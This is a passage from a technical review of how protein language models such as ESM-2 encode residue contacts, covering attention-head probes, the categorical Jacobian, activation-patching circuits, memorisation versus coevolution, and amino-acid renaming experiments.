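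The definition of contact also changes. Thorstenson used a cutoff of 8 angstroms on both sets, but measured it between C-beta atoms on the standard benchmark and between C-alpha atoms on the filtered set. If the side chains of two residues point towards each other and their C-alpha atoms are 9.5 angstroms apart, their C-beta atoms are only about 6.5 angstroms apart, because each is about 1.5 angstroms closer to the other residue. A probe that predicts a contact for this pair is therefore correct on the standard benchmark, but the same prediction counts as a false positive on the filtered set.

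The Jacobian's larger fall could be due to memorisation, since both methods read the same model and were tested with the same change of proteins and atoms. Thorstenson attributes part of the Jacobian's earlier advantage over the best single head to memorisation. But the Jacobian also fell further on the CASP14 targets, to 0.103, so it may instead work less well on hard proteins.

In another respect, the gap could understate the effect of overlap, because proteins with less than 50 percent identity can still be related and share a fold, and the filter leaves them in the training data. Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues (2024) found in *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* that splitting by sequence similarity still left proteins with similar three-dimensional structures in both the training and test sets. The upper bound therefore applies only to close sequence relatives,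 not to everything the model might have retained about a fold.

A cleaner experiment would control the training data. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* does this for function prediction, using training and test sets with no detectable common ancestry between them. For contacts, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with a set of protein families and one without, and test both on those families. Both tests would use the same proteins and contact definition, so any difference in results would come from the training sequences.

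### Is attention an explanation?

None of these controls shows that a model relies on its contact heads. Researchers have debated a similar question about text models since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged the habit of explaining a model's decision by pointing to the words with the largest attention weights.

"Attention Is Not Explanation" mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then combine the results with one attention layer. One model gave a film review a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative, with high attention on the word "waste". Different weights, focused on other words, gave the same score, and randomly reordering the original weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. Across the paper's datasets, attention also agreed only weakly with other measures of how much each word mattered.

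Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first wrong. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights could have had little effect there.

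One test put a model's attention weights into a simpler network that processed each word separately. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the simpler network had an F1 of 0.753 with the original model's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. It reached 0.503 with weights from a second model, which was trained to attend differently while giving similar predictions. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered, even if other weights could produce similar predictions.

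A recurrent network mixes information between words before attention acts, which is one reason equal attention weights can work so well. In a protein transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so the model must use it to benefit from context. But the model may not need any particular head, since hundreds of others could supply the same information.

Another reason for caution is that contact heads are mostly in the last layers, where each residue's vector has already been mixed with information from other residues many times. A large weight on residue 90 might matter because of its amino acid, or because its vector carries information about the rest of the protein. Attention seems to be a poorer guide to the importance of individual inputs once their vectors include information from elsewhere. On the film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a word's importance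 was about 0.44 in the recurrent model, and 0.67 in a simpler model whose word vectors contained no context.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. An attention head that follows contacts between residues is a very plausible explanation to a biologist, but how precisely it matches them doesn't measure faithfulness. In *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025) similarly warn that even if attention captures the relevant interactions between residues, the model may not use them when it generates a sequence.

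The match between attention heads and contacts doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it comes from comparing attention weights with measured structures, not with the model's predictions.

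## Does the model use this information when it predicts residues?

The model does use this information, at least in part. When Zhang and colleagues changed one residue in a protein, the largest shifts in ESM-2's predictions were mostly at residues that touch it. They fitted no probe, so the effect must come from ESM-2 itself. The parts of the model that produce the effect are less clear. Researchers have traced the components behind two simpler kinds of residue prediction, but nobody seems to have switched off the contact heads of a model trained only on sequences and measured how well it still predicts residues.

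### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

Each hidden state in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 has 1,280 numbers, but the model turns the final hidden state into scores for only 20 amino acids, so many changes to that state don't affect the scores. Suppose one of its numbers, c, records whether a residue touches residue 10, and the final step ignores c. A probe could identify these contacts perfectly by reading c, but changing c would not change any prediction. c might be left over from an earlier step or be a by-product of something else the model learned.

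*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a possible case of unused information in transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. Zeroing the five attention heads that best matched known gene regulation left the model's AUROC in a gene-perturbation test unchanged at 0.704, as did making the attention in those heads uniform. However, the test may not be sensitive enough to settle the matter, since even an intervention on another layer that did disrupt the model lowered the AUROC by only 0.005.

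To test whether the model uses this information, researchers can edit the input sequence, disable a component (ablation), or copy in internal values from a different run (activation patching), then check whether the model's predictions change.

### The categorical Jacobian

Zhang and colleagues edited the input. Their method, the categorical Jacobian, replaces each residue in turn with every other amino acid and records how the model's scores shift at every position. Let $f(x)_{jb}$ be the logit, or score before the softmax, that the model gives amino acid b at position j. Let $x^{i\to a}$ be the sequence with amino acid a placed at position i. The method fills in the table

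$$D_{ia,jb} = f(x^{i\to a})_{jb} - f(x)_{jb}$$

For a protein of 200 residues, this takes 3,801 runs of the model, one for the original sequence and 19 for each position. The table has 16 million entries.

A Potts model shows why this should reveal contacts. Its logit for b at position j is $h_j(b) + \sum_k J_{kj}(x_k, b)$. Changing residue i affects only one term of the sum, so

$$D_{ia,jb} = J_{ij}(a,b) - J_{ij}(x_i,b)$$

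The second term is the same for every a, so subtracting the average over a removes it. This leaves the coupling table, provided that the table's rows and columns average zero. For a Potts model, the method therefore returns the couplings exactly. A transformer has no coupling table, so the method measures the nearest equivalent.

In the earlier toy protein with only two amino acids, K and E, residue 10 is K, and the logits at position 90 are −0.69 for K and +0.69 for E. Changing residue 10 to E swaps the two logits.

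| Residue 10 becomes | Shift for K at 90 | Shift for E at 90 | K, centred | E, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (no change) | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| E | +1.39 | −1.39 | +0.69 | −0.69 |

Centring subtracts each column's average, here 0.69 and −0.69, and recovers the Potts couplings. Zhang and colleagues then symmetrise the table so that the effects of position 10 on position 90 and of 90 on 10 count equally. The pair's score is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is 1.39, as before.

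The last step is APC, which removes the background from the pair scores just as it does for a Potts model.

In a Potts model, a small change to a residue's numerical encoding reveals the same couplings as a complete substitution. ESM-2 barely responds to small changes, and its contact maps improved as the researchers increased the step size, with complete substitutions giving the best maps. ESM-2's response is therefore not linear, and the resulting table describes how the model behaves around one sequence, whereas Potts couplings apply to a whole protein family.

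### How well the Jacobian finds contacts

Zhang and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 on 1,431 proteins of 200 to 600 residues. They compared the Jacobian with the supervised contact head and with inverse covariance, a linear model fitted to an alignment. Earlier work had found inverse covariance comparable to a Potts model.

| Method | What it draws on | Average P@L/2 |
|---|---|---|
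| Inverse covariance | an alignment for each protein | 0.67 |
| Categorical Jacobian | ESM-2's output scores | 0.80 |
| Contact head | ESM-2's attention maps, with weights fitted to known structures | 0.87 |

The benchmark is fairly easy because every protein has more than 1,000 sequences in its alignment and the 10-angstrom cutoff is loose. With a stricter cutoff, Thorstenson measured a precision of 0.742 for the same size of ESM-2 on 200 of these proteins. Precision was 0.234 for the 8-million-parameter version and 0.655 for the 150-million-parameter version, so most of the gain comes well before the largest models.

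The method fits nothing to known structures and uses them only at the end, to check the map. It records only the amino-acid scores that ESM-2 was trained to produce, not attention maps or hidden states. If ESM-2 stored contacts but never used them, they would not show up in the Jacobian. A precision of 0.80 is therefore strong evidence that ESM-2's scores for a residue depend on the residues it touches.

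This dependence doesn't necessarily make the predictions better. Squaring the entries discards their direction, so a shift towards the wrong amino acid counts as much as a shift towards the right one. Zhang and colleagues provide some reassurance by comparing individual entries with the couplings from the linear model. The correlation rose with model size and levelled off at 150 million parameters, so the larger models' responses tend to favour the combinations that occur in real families.

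The procedure also substitutes residues without masking any, so ESM-2's input includes residue 90 when it scores the amino acids at position 90. This isn't quite the same task as filling in a masked residue. Masking position j before recording its logits would be closer to training but would require many more runs.

Output scores can also reflect dependencies other than contact. *Protein Language Models Capture Structural and Functional Epistasis in a Zero-Shot Setting* studies epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on the rest of the sequence. Epistasis calculated from raw model scores corresponded to contacts. After a nonlinear transformation put the scores on the same scale as laboratory measurements, the calculated epistasis shifted towards functional links between distant sites.

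### Tracing a contact prediction with activation patching

The Jacobian measures how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, but not how the model computes them. *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, 2025) examines that internal computation. It starts from an observation by Zhang and colleagues that, in a mostly masked sequence, the contact head often misses the contacts between two segments until one more neighbouring residue is unmasked, and then suddenly predicts them.

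They picked two proteins for which recovery jumps sharply in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. Recovery is the total predicted contact probability between the two segments, divided by the same total when the whole sequence is visible. In MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, unmasking two more residues raises recovery from 0.02 to 0.58. In TOP2, a yeast enzyme that untangles DNA, unmasking four more raises it from 0.06 to 0.86.

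Each protein thus provides two almost identical inputs with very different results, a "clean" one with high recovery and a "corrupted" one with low recovery. Activation patching runs the model on the clean input but overwrites one internal value, a, with its value from the corrupted run. The indirect effect is the change in recovery m:

$$IE(a) = m(\text{clean},\ a \leftarrow a_{\text{corrupted}}) - m(\text{clean})$$

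If recovery fell from 0.58 to 0.50, the effect would be −0.08. The internal values are the activations of sparse autoencoder features. They come from Adams and colleagues' autoencoders for eight layers, with 4,096 features each. With about 400 positions, that makes about 13 million combinations of feature and position. Patching each one separately would take too long, so Nainani and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients.

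They then kept the highest-ranked combinations at their clean values and set all the others to their corrupted values. Keeping 2,401 combinations in MetXA (0.022 percent of the total) and 1,801 in TOP2 (0.015 percent) was enough to retain 70 percent of the clean recovery.

Those percentages make the circuit look smaller than it is. The autoencoders allow only 64 active features per position in each layer, so a protein of 400 residues has about 205,000 active combinations of feature and position, and the circuits contain roughly 1 percent of them. The remaining features keep their values from an input that differs by two or four residues, rather than being switched off. The circuit therefore explains the jump between two nearly identical inputs, but it would not predict the contacts by itself.

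### Motif detectors and domain detectors

To interpret the features, the researchers repeated the search one layer at a time and inspected the proteins that activated each feature most. In layer 4 they found features they call motif detectors, which respond to short sequence patterns. In later layers they found domain detectors, which respond to particular protein domains or families. The table shows how many combinations each layer needed, how many of those the researchers could label, and the effect of disabling the labelled ones. The last column gives that effect as a share of the recovery that the layer's features have to account for.

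| Protein and layer | Needed | Labelled | Lost without the labelled ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA, layer 4 | 30 | 10 motif | 35% |
| MetXA, layer 8 | 11 | 5 domain | 47% |
| MetXA, layer 12 | 50 | 8 domain | 38% |
| TOP2, layer 4 | 29 | 13 motif | 19% |
| TOP2, layer 12 | 18 | 5 domain | 31% |
| TOP2, layer 16 | 25 | 6 domain | 16% |

In every layer, more than half of the combinations have no label, and the labelled ones account for less than half of the effect. Nine of the ten motif detectors in MetXA respond to a single amino acid at a fixed offset, such as an isoleucine two positions ahead, so the term "motif" overstates their complexity.

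The domain labels were more reliable. On reviewed proteins from the UniProt database, at least 17 of the 23 proposed domain detectors separated proteins with the domain from proteins without it at an AUROC above 0.95. In MetXA, however, disabling the layer 12 detectors for domains the protein doesn't have caused a 29 percent drop, compared with 8 percent for detectors of its own domain. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. The labels could also be too narrow, if those detectors respond to something that several families share.

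Nainani and colleagues used path patching to test whether motif detectors feed domain detectors. They set one motif feature to its corrupted value and recorded the resulting value of a later domain feature. Then, in a fresh clean run, they set only that domain feature to the recorded value, so any fall in recovery must have come through the link between the two features. In MetXA, detectors for phenylalanine, isoleucine, methionine and tyrosine at fixed offsets all influenced a detector for the enzyme's own fold. Path patching shows this influence, but it doesn't show that a domain detector stays off without its motifs, so it doesn't establish the "gating" that Nainani and colleagues describe.

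The autoencoders also miss part of the computation. They don't reconstruct hidden states perfectly, so the researchers added the reconstruction error back in. In layer 8 of TOP2, the error alone gave a recovery of 0.59, just below the 0.60 that the circuit had to reach, so the features don't capture what matters in that layer. The researchers excluded that layer from the analysis.

The larger limitation is that Nainani and colleagues measured the output of the supervised contact head, not ESM-2's own predictions. Their circuit shows how information reaches the attention maps that the contact head takes as input, in two proteins chosen for their sharp jumps. It doesn't show that ESM-2 uses the same features to predict amino acids. The same patching would show whether it does if the score were the log probability of a masked residue in one of the two segments.

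### How models complete repeats

Researchers have traced how models predict residues in proteins that contain the same segment twice. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, appended a copy of a protein domain to itself. ESM-2's perplexity fell to about 1, which means it predicted the residues with almost no uncertainty. The same happened with random sequences, which have no evolutionary history.

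They then edited the second copy. In one domain, ESM-2 predicted with certainty that the masked residue was tryptophan, the residue at the matching position in the other copy. Masking that matching position too made the prediction uncertain again, while masking a different position didn't. Replacing the matching tryptophan with lysine made ESM-2 predict lysine, a charged residue, where it had previously favoured large water-repelling ones. The results were similar across thousands of domains. The model was evidently copying, even when the copied residue contradicted what it had learned about the domain.

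This also shows a weakness of the categorical Jacobian. In a protein with two copies of a segment, changing a residue in one copy shifts the prediction at the matching position in the other, so the two residues would get a high score whether or not they touch.

Pomerants and colleagues identified the components that do the copying in ESM-3 and ESMC. ESM-3 also learned from structures, but ESMC is a model of sequences only, and its mechanism is similar. The researchers compared each sequence with a counterfactual version in which every residue of the unmasked copy had become its most similar substitute. They ranked attention heads and the small networks between them by their effect on the log probability of the correct residue. Then they gave everything outside the top-ranked set its counterfactual value and measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that survived:

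$$F = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{circuit}} - \bar{L}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\bar{L}_{\text{full}} - \bar{L}_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

If the average log probability is −0.1 for the full model, −3.1 for the counterfactual and −0.4 for the circuit, F is 2.7/3.0, or 0.90. In ESM-3, about 14 percent of components were enough to reach an F of 0.85 on identical repeats, and about 17 percent on repeats with mutations.

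The model predicts the masked residue in stages. Early heads that attend at fixed distances, together with neurons that respond to similar amino acids, build a description of each residue's surroundings. In the middle layers, a few induction heads use these descriptions to attend from the masked residue to its counterpart in the other copy of the segment, and raise the score of the amino acid there. Later layers refine the scores. The model therefore relies on an attention head's link between two particular positions to predict a residue, but the link is between copies of a segment, not between residues in contact. The analysis covered only cases where the model's answer was correct.

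### How a small model starts a protein

Most protein sequences begin with methionine. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, traced how the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 predicts it. When the first residue was masked, the model predicted methionine in 57 of 63 test sequences, including shuffled and random ones. It also predicted methionine for most of 500 proteins that start with a different residue.

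Zeroing the output of the last attention layer at the masked position broke the prediction in 91 percent of sequences. Removing only the eighth head in that layer broke it in about 65 percent, while removing any other single head made little difference. The eighth head attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the sequence and adds a signal that favours methionine. Vig and colleagues had excluded attention to such markers from their scores, but the model uses it here.

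Other signals can outweigh the methionine signal. When the researchers put a run of alanines after the masked residue, the score for methionine hardly changed, while the score for alanine rose with each one added and overtook it after nine or ten. When they disabled everything except a minimal circuit, it predicted methionine at 41 percent of positions inside the chain. The full model never predicted methionine there, because other parts of the model normally override the circuit.

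This kind of competition complicates any ablation of contact heads. If several sources raise the probability of the same amino acid, removing one may change that probability without changing the top prediction.

### Switching off the contact heads

In *RumiFold*, removing four contact heads from a text model trained on structures made it fold proteins less accurately. This is the closest published test of contact heads, but it used a different kind of model, one that predicts structures instead of residues.

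In ESM-2, the contact heads and the Jacobian point to largely the same pairs. Thorstenson compared the top L/2 pairs from each and found a Jaccard overlap of about 0.59, so roughly three quarters of each list also appears in the other. We would expect this overlap if the contact heads produce the dependence in the output, but also if the heads and the output tracked contacts for separate reasons.

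Thorstenson also reports an ablation of ESM-2, but of whole layers instead of heads. The paper describes replacing the hidden states at every position with an average hidden state and then computing the Jacobian. Precision fell from 0.733 to 0.680 for a replacement at layer 32, and to 0.605 for one at layer 16. These figures can't come from the procedure as described. If every position had the same hidden state whatever the input, later layers would have no information about which residue had changed, and the whole Jacobian would be zero. The actual intervention must have been milder, so the drops are hard to interpret.

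Ablating the contact heads would take little compute, but the choice of method matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two common methods. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, which reduces that risk.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) shows that it is easy to ablate a head incorrectly by zeroing part of a layer's output after the layer has mixed the outputs of its heads, which doesn't isolate one head. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The paper also recommends using a continuous measure instead of plain accuracy, and comparing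 the chosen heads with control heads from the same layers on data not used to choose the heads.

One test for ESM-2 would be to ablate the ten attention heads that best predict contacts and measure the change in the log probability of masked residues, then ablate ten other heads from the same layers as a control. If the model uses contacts, the log probability should fall most for residues that have many long-range contacts and whose identity depends on their partners. A null result would be harder to interpret, because hundreds of other heads could compensate for the missing ones.

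A more precise version would leave the heads running and block only their attention to residues in contact. Jedryszek and Crook did the equivalent for the methionine head, and found that blocking only its attention to the start marker had nearly the same effect as removing the whole head. For contact heads, the control would block equally large attention weights between residues that don't touch. Researchers could also recompute the categorical Jacobian with the contact heads disabled. If the contacts faded from the map, but stayed when the control heads were disabled instead, the contact heads would be responsible for connecting touching residues in the model's predictions.

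## Has the model learned folding, coevolution or stored sequence patterns?

The evidence best fits a combination of coevolution and stored patterns. ESM-2 seems to store which residues vary together in known proteins, and to retrieve this information when the input contains stretches of sequence similar to those in its training data. Its accuracy depends heavily on how many relatives a protein has, which would be odd if it had learned the physics of folding. A test that Batra and Keluskar presented in November 2026 excludes only a narrow version of the coevolution account, though they offered it as evidence against that account.

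### Three hypotheses

Zhang and colleagues consider three ways in which ESM-2 could predict contacts:

- Physics: the model has learned how forces between residues fold a chain, and works out the fold of each new sequence.
- Family lookup: the model stores a separate coevolution model for each protein family. It recognises the family and retrieves that family's contacts.
- Segment lookup: the model stores small coevolution models for pairs of short segments, which different families can share.

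Suppose that a helix around residue 10 packs against another around residue 90. With family lookup, the model has to identify the protein's family before it can predict the contact. With segment lookup, the two helices and the distance between them along the chain are enough, even if the rest of the protein is unfamiliar. The hypotheses make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Protein with few known relatives | Protein with a piece missing | Protein with most residues hidden |
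|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | as accurate as for other proteins | a different fold, or none | most of the chain is needed |
| Family lookup | less accurate | same contacts as in the full protein | any residues that identify the family will do |
| Segment lookup | less accurate, unless other families share the segments | same contacts as in the full protein | residues next to the contact help most |

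Both kinds of lookup involve coevolution and stored patterns. They differ in how large a pattern the model has to recognise.

### Accuracy and the number of relatives

ESM-1b takes a single sequence as input, but Rao and colleagues found that its precision correlated somewhat with the number of sequences in the protein's alignment, which indicates how many of its relatives were in the training data. Lin and colleagues grouped proteins by their number of matches in ESM-2's training set. Larger models did better in every group, according to the figure caption reproduced in Jackson's *Predicting protein folding from single sequences with Meta AI ESM-2* (2023). Zhang and colleagues say the correlation between accuracy and the number of relatives is high at all model sizes, and argue that a model that had learned the physics of folding shouldn't show it.

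Proteins with no known relatives provide a stricter test. *SPOT-Contact-LM* examined 46 of them, 41 of which also had no relatives in the database used to train ESM-1b. ESM-1b's long-range P@L/5 on the 46 was about 16 percent, compared with 66.1 percent on Rao and colleagues' benchmark, where every protein has relatives. It did no better than SPOT-Contact and trRosetta, which also scored about 16 percent without the alignments that are normally their main source of information.

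A score of 16 percent is still well above chance, so ESM-1b must have learned something that carries over to unfamiliar proteins. Its lead over Gremlin on small families points the same way, because a separate coevolution model for each family couldn't use patterns learned from other families. (ESM-1b also did better on alignments of more than 16,000 sequences, where earlier work had found that Gremlin stops improving.)

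These results rule out a model that relies only on physics, but not one that has also learned some general rules of folding. Any statistical model tends to do better where it has more data, and proteins without relatives may be hard to predict for other reasons. For example, some may have no stable fold in isolation.

If larger models had learned more about folding in general, their advantage should persist on unfamiliar proteins. In Thorstenson's tests, the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 led the 650-million-parameter version by 2.8 points on the standard benchmark, but by only 0.4 points on the 29 proteins without close relatives in the training data. Thorstenson attributes part of the larger model's usual advantage to memorisation. But with so few proteins, a true lead of 2.8 points could easily go undetected.

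Evidence from mutations also favours the view that the models learn evolutionary statistics. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* found that general protein language models predict the effects of mutations best when the probabilities they assign to sequences match the evolutionary patterns among a protein's relatives.

### Proteins with a piece missing

Cells can make several versions of a protein, called isoforms, from one gene by splicing its RNA in different ways. Some isoforms lack a piece from the middle of a folded region. The remaining sequence is nearly identical to the full protein's, but it often can't fold the same way because the missing piece held the structure together.

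Zhang and colleagues collected 18 such isoforms and predicted their structures with ESMFold, OmegaFold (which uses a different language model) and AlphaFold2 (which uses an alignment). All three generally predicted that the remaining residues keep the shape they have in the full protein.

One isoform of myoglobin, the oxygen-storing protein in muscle, lacks two helices. ESMFold, AlphaFold2 and OmegaFold all predicted structures for it that were close to the matching part of normal myoglobin, with root-mean-square distances between corresponding atoms of 0.81, 0.49 and 1.01 angstroms, respectively. But the missing helices normally cover a patch of water-repelling residues, which the predicted structures leave exposed. A real chain would tend to bury those residues, stick to other chains or stay unfolded.

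Either kind of lookup would produce this result, because the remaining segments are still recognisable and still have their usual partners. The result is weaker evidence about ESM-2 itself, because ESMFold adds modules trained on known structures. Nearly all of those structures are of folded proteins, so the modules had little opportunity to learn when a chain doesn't fold. AlphaFold2 makes the same mistake without a protein language model. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no experimental evidence of these isoforms' actual shapes.

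The error matters in practice because researchers use these tools on isoforms. *Predicting the structural impact of human alternative splicing* used AlphaFold2 to predict structures for more than 11,000 human isoforms, some of which may not fold at all.

The review *AI for Biologists* (2026) states that a protein language model that predicts contacts has no representation of the forces that drive folding, which is more than the experiments with relatives and isoforms establish. Those experiments show that the predictions don't follow the physics of folding, but a model could represent some of the relevant chemistry and still predict contacts mostly by looking up stored patterns. The same review notes that hidden states group amino acids by charge and by how strongly they repel water, and both properties affect folding.

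### How much of the sequence does the model need?

To distinguish family lookup from segment lookup, Zhang and colleagues hid most of a protein and measured how much they had to reveal before ESM-2's contact head predicted a contact again. They chose two 11-residue segments that the contact head had linked in the full sequence, and masked everything else. They then revealed more residues in one of three ways: next to the outer end of each segment, at random positions throughout the protein, or at random positions at least 30 residues away from the segments.

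They measured recovery by comparing the contact probabilities $b_{ij}$ in the masked sequence with the probabilities $a_{ij}$ in the full one:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}$$

If two pairs of residues have contact probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 in the full sequence, and 0.1 and 0.2 in the masked one, recovery is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9² + 0.8²), or 0.17. The researchers counted a contact as recovered when this value was above 0.5.

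| Distance between segment centres | Segment pairs tested | Flank on each side at which half had recovered | Share of recoveries with a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 residues | 4,022 | 16 residues | 82% |
| 50 to 100 residues | 1,273 | 22 residues | 76% |
| More than 100 residues | 304 | 30 residues | 64% |

For the closest segments, revealing 16 residues on each side makes 54 of the protein's 200 to 600 residues visible. Revealing neighbouring residues was about three times as effective as revealing the same number at random for these segments, and about 2.5 times as effective for segments further apart. ESM-2 evidently doesn't need the whole chain, whereas a calculation based on physics presumably would.

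Recovery was often sudden. In SusD, a bacterial protein that binds starch, two helices around residues 225 and 421 touch. The contact head didn't predict this contact with 13 residues revealed on each side, but predicted it fully with 14. The last column of the table counts jumps of more than 0.5 when the flanks grew by one residue. Nine in ten of these jumps happened by the time 85 to 94 residues were visible.

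We would expect a sudden jump if the model has to recognise a pattern before it can retrieve the contact. The contact head exaggerates the jump somewhat because it passes its score through a sigmoid, so a rise in the score from −1.5 to 1.5 takes the probability from 0.18 to 0.82. But a rise of that size in the score would still be a large response to revealing one or two more residues when about 50 are already visible.

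Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores pairs of motifs, and that the probability of a contact between residues a and b depends mainly on the sequence around each of them:

$$P\big(\text{contact}_{ab} \mid \text{seq}[a \pm s],\ \text{seq}[b \pm s]\big)$$

The width s varies from motif to motif. The researchers add that they can't fully rule out family lookup, because a continuous stretch of sequence might be enough to identify the whole protein. This alternative is serious because a model that identified the family from runs of neighbouring residues would also do better with flanking residues than with random ones. Protein families have characteristic runs, and scattered residues reveal few of them.

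The experiment had no control that revealed an equally long continuous stretch elsewhere in the same protein. If that stretch restored the contact just as well, the model would be recognising the protein family. If only the neighbouring residues restored it, segment lookup would be the better explanation.

Other observations suggest that ESM-2 does recognise larger units. In some cases, the contact head also predicted contacts in parts of the protein that were still masked, so the stored pattern was larger than the visible one. Nainani and colleagues found features for whole domains when they traced two of these jumps. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* reports that ESM-2's representations place closely related proteins near each other. The model may well use both kinds of lookup, with short motifs helping it identify a domain and the domain making further contacts more likely.

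### Would the coevolution fit in the model?

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many parameters it would take to store the coevolution of all known families. They assumed 20,000 families with an average length of 256 residues. There are 32,640 pairs of positions in a protein of that length, and a Potts model needs a table of 400 numbers for each pair:

$$20{,}000 \times 32{,}640 \times 400 = 261 \text{ billion}$$

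This is 17 times the size of the largest ESM-2. But most pairs don't touch, so the researchers made a second estimate with at most four contacts per residue, two with neighbours in the chain and two with distant residues. They give the result as 4 billion. The product as printed is twice that:

$$20{,}000 \times 256 \times 4 \times 400 = 8.2 \text{ billion}$$

It counts every contact from both ends, though. Counting each contact once gives 4.1 billion, which is probably what they intended.

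They point out that 4.1 billion parameters is close to the size at which ESM-2 stops improving much, around 3 billion. The agreement is suggestive at best, because the estimate depends heavily on how the model stores the information. If contacts shared 256 amino-acid tables, as in Bhattacharya and colleagues' factored attention, each contact would need only three numbers, for the partner's position, the choice of table and the interaction strength. The 10.2 million contacts would then take about 31 million numbers, less than a hundredth of 4.1 billion. The model would need more parameters to recognise which contacts apply to a given sequence, and nobody knows how many.

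The point at which models stop improving also depends on how they were trained. EvolutionaryScale reports that the 600-million-parameter ESMC rivals the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, and that the returns from scaling ESMC had not diminished at 6 billion parameters. If ESM-2 had levelled off because it lacked the capacity to store more coevolutionary information, a model a fifth of its size shouldn't be able to match it.

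The estimate shows that a full Potts model for every family would not fit into ESM-2, so the model must compress what it stores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sharing motifs between families would achieve this. They also see a drawback, since ESM-2 predicts poorly when members of one family have several stable shapes.

### Renaming the amino acids

Batra and Keluskar renamed the 20 amino acids consistently. For example, every lysine might become a phenylalanine and every glutamate a serine. No two amino acids got the same new name, so the renaming lost no information.

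In the earlier toy alignment, columns 10 and 90 always held K and E in opposite arrangements. After renaming, they hold F and S:

| Protein | Column 10 | Column 90 | Column 10, renamed | Column 90, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | K | E | F | S |
| B | E | K | S | F |
| C | K | E | F | S |
| D | E | K | S | F |

Each column is still evenly split, and the mutual information is still 0.69. A method that uses only the statistics of the columns must therefore predict the same contacts as before.

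Batra and Keluskar proved this for Potts models. Let π(a) be the new name of amino acid a, and move each fitted value to the new names:

$$h_i^{\pi}(\pi(a)) = h_i(a), \qquad J_{ij}^{\pi}(\pi(a),\pi(b)) = J_{ij}(a,b)$$

Every renamed sequence then has the same energy as the original. The probability of each residue given the others also stays the same, because its denominator adds up the same terms in a different order. The penalty on large values doesn't change either. No other set of values can fit the renamed alignment better, because reversing the names would then give a better fit to the original alignment than the best one. The contact score squares and adds the entries of each table, so reordering them doesn't change the score.

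The proof requires that the penalty treat all amino acids equally and that the gap symbol not be renamed. When both conditions held and the fit started from zero, a Potts model fitted by pseudolikelihood gave identical top predictions for two proteins before and after renaming. In a test where the penalty varied by up to 50 percent between amino acids, only 85 percent of the top predictions remained after renaming.

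### What happened to the language models

The researchers ran the same test on ESM-2, MSA Transformer and AMPLIFY, reading contacts from ESM-2 with the categorical Jacobian. Overlap is the share of a model's top L/2 pairs that remain in its top L/2 after renaming. Because the proteins had only 51 to 164 residues, the researchers included pairs as close as 12 positions apart.

They compared renaming amino acids at random with renaming them only among similar ones, such as lysine and arginine or serine and threonine. The columns show the number of amino acids renamed.

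| Model | Renaming | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million | random | 0.702 | 0.354 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| ESM-2, 650 million | among similar residues | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | random | 0.775 | 0.471 | 0.244 | 0.147 |
| MSA Transformer | among similar residues | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.640 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million | random | 0.559 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
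| AMPLIFY, 120 million | among similar residues | 0.770 | 0.671 | 0.493 | 0.414 |
| Potts model | any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After a complete random renaming, ESM-2 keeps no more of its predictions than expected by chance, about 0.018 for these nine proteins. The last column isn't quite a fair comparison, because five amino acids have no similar partner and keep their names in the milder version. But the gap is just as clear when both versions rename ten amino acids. ESM-2 then keeps 0.100 of its predictions after the random renaming and 0.684 after the milder one.

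Larger models did no better with random renaming, with an overlap of 0.042 for the smallest ESM-2 and 0.035 for the 3-billion-parameter version. With renaming among similar residues, overlap rose with model size. Renaming also made ESM-2 worse at predicting the effects of mutations. On 11 sets of laboratory measurements, random renaming lowered the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects by 0.52 on average, while renaming among similar residues lowered it by 0.19.

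Random renaming changes more of the sequence than renaming within groups of similar amino acids, but that can't explain why it is more harmful, at least in cytochrome c. When Batra and Keluskar renamed this protein's amino acids within similar groups, 76 of its 104 positions changed, and ESM-2 kept 35 to 37 of its top 52 pairs. When they put random amino acids at the same 76 positions, ESM-2 kept at most one.

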